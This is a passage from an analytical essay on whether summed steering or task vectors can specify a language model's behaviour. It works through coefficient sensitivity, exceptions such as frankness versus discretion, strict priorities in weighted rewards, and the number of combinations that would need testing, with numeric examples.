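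A term such as "0.5 × warmth" has no definite meaning until someone measures the response to that vector in that model and layer. In one maze, Turner found that the top-right vector had minor effects at a coefficient of 0.5, pulled the agent strongly to the corner at 1, and moved it down and to the left at 20. In the language model that Feng and colleagues steered, the same coefficient had a large effect for one trait and almost none for another. If other vectors in the sum change the response, the measurement has to include them too.

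### Rules with exceptions

Even if all these conditions held, a list of vectors would have trouble representing an exception, such as "be frank, except about another person's secrets". A sum with frankness at coefficient a and discretion at coefficient b adds the same total to the activations whether the user asks about a film or a friend's medical history. If frankness and discretion are opposite directions of equal length, the net shift toward frankness is proportional to a − b in both cases, so no choice of coefficients makes it positive for the film and negative for the medical history.

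A defender can reply that adding the same vector need not have the same effect on every prompt, because the later layers are nonlinear and receive information about the prompt as well as the vector. For example, a discretion vector might affect the output only when the model has already detected a secret.

Suppose a unit in a later layer makes the model withhold information when its input exceeds 1.5. A prompt about a secret adds 1 to this input, any other prompt adds 0, and the discretion vector adds an amount equal to its coefficient.

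| Coefficient of discretion | Input, secret | Input, no secret | What the model withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Nothing |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Secrets only |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Everything |

With a coefficient of 1, a constant vector produces the intended exception, so the reply is correct that a sum can behave differently by context. But the exception depends on a threshold that came from training and appears nowhere in the list. The designer didn't choose this threshold and may not know it exists. An unrelated edit can also remove the exception. If the designer changes the politeness vector and it contributes another 0.6 to the same unit, the total when there is no secret rises from 1 to 1.6, and the model starts withholding everything.

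Real networks do depend on context in this way. Mini and colleagues found that the maze network pursues different goals in different situations, which can make a vector useful in one maze and useless in another. A developer therefore has reason to expect exceptions to a vector's effect, but no reason to expect that they will be the exceptions the developer wants.

Task vectors can represent exceptions more easily than steering vectors can. A developer could fine-tune a model on frank answers to most questions and discreet answers about secrets, and a single task vector could contain the whole rule. A separate discretion vector would also work if it changed the model only on prompts about secrets, as weight disentanglement requires. But the exception would depend on the training examples and what the model learned from them, while the specification would list only each vector's name and coefficient.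 If the developer trained frankness and discretion separately, with no examples where they conflict, the merged model would handle conflicts between them in a way nobody specified.

An input-dependent gate could supply the missing condition by reducing frankness when the activations indicate a secret. The gate would be part of the specification, and someone would have to check that it reliably detects secrets. A prompt can state the condition directly, although the model may not follow it.

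Strict priorities are a related problem, because a weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one goal outweigh a loss on another. This is easiest to see with rewards. Suppose honesty should always come before kindness. A blunt true answer scores 1 for honesty and 2 for kindness, while a comforting false one scores 0 and 10. If kindness has a weight of 1, the true answer gets the higher total only when the weight on honesty is above 8. If another false answer scores 20 for kindness, the weight on honesty has to be above 18.

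If the scores have known limits, a large enough weight on honesty can reproduce the order. This is risky with vectors, because a very large coefficient can make the text incoherent. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear combinations of rewards can't represent every kind of human preference. They found that averaging helped even with some measures that were not linear in the training rewards, so the method may still be useful.

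### How many combinations need testing

A specification with ten components has 45 pairs and 120 triples:

10 × 9 / 2 = 45

10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120.

If each component can have three strengths, each pair has 9 settings and each triple has 27. That gives 405 settings for pairs and 3,240 for triples, or 3,645 in total. Testing each setting on 50 prompts from each of 20 kinds of input would require more than 3.6 million answers. Judges would then have to score each answer for all ten behaviours and for any side effects.

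The evidence so far doesn't justify assuming that all interference comes from pairs of vectors. Zhu's merged adapters and the image models of Hazimeh and colleagues both did well in pairs but had problems as the number of task vectors grew. If all interference did come from pairs, testing only pairs would be enough, because the developer could predict the full sum from the ten separate effects and 45 pairwise corrections.

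The same numbers also make the proposal attractive, because nobody has to separately build each of Turner's millions of configurations or the 1,024 combinations available from 20 trained models. But a developer who offers all of them to users still needs evidence about how they behave. If the effects were reliably additive, tests of the components would provide most of that evidence. Without that guarantee, the developer can end up doing extra testing in place of the training work they avoided.

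### The case for a few small adjustments

A defender of summed vectors can avoid much of this burden by using them only to adjust a model's existing behaviour. Suppose a developer adds three vectors to a chat model that already follows instructions, declines harmful requests and usually protects secrets. The vectors only have to make the model somewhat warmer, more concise and less sycophantic without changing the rest of its behaviour.

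Three vectors form only three pairs and one triple. If the developer fixes the coefficients, users will see just one combination, so the tests can concentrate on it. They can cover the prompts users send and likely exceptions, such as requests for someone's private information. Testing the vectors and pairs separately still helps find the cause of a failure, but the developer doesn't need to understand every possible combination before releasing one.

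Modest strengths also help. Braun and colleagues simplified a model's language at a low coefficient without harming fluency, and the effects of the Inventive and Nervous vectors added almost exactly. There is also some evidence from merging weights, since human judges usually preferred Jang and colleagues' merges of three models to prompting. These results make it reasonable to try a new set of three, though they don't guarantee that it will work.

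This is a good use of sums of vectors, but the list does much less than a full specification would. The base model's training supplies most of the behaviour, including nearly all the exceptions, and the vectors adjust it. The developer therefore has to check that the adjustments leave those exceptions intact. A frankness vector that works well on ordinary questions could still weaken the model's protection of secrets, even at a modest strength. The checks apply only to the model tested, because the same list of names and coefficients could produce different behaviour after the base model is updated.
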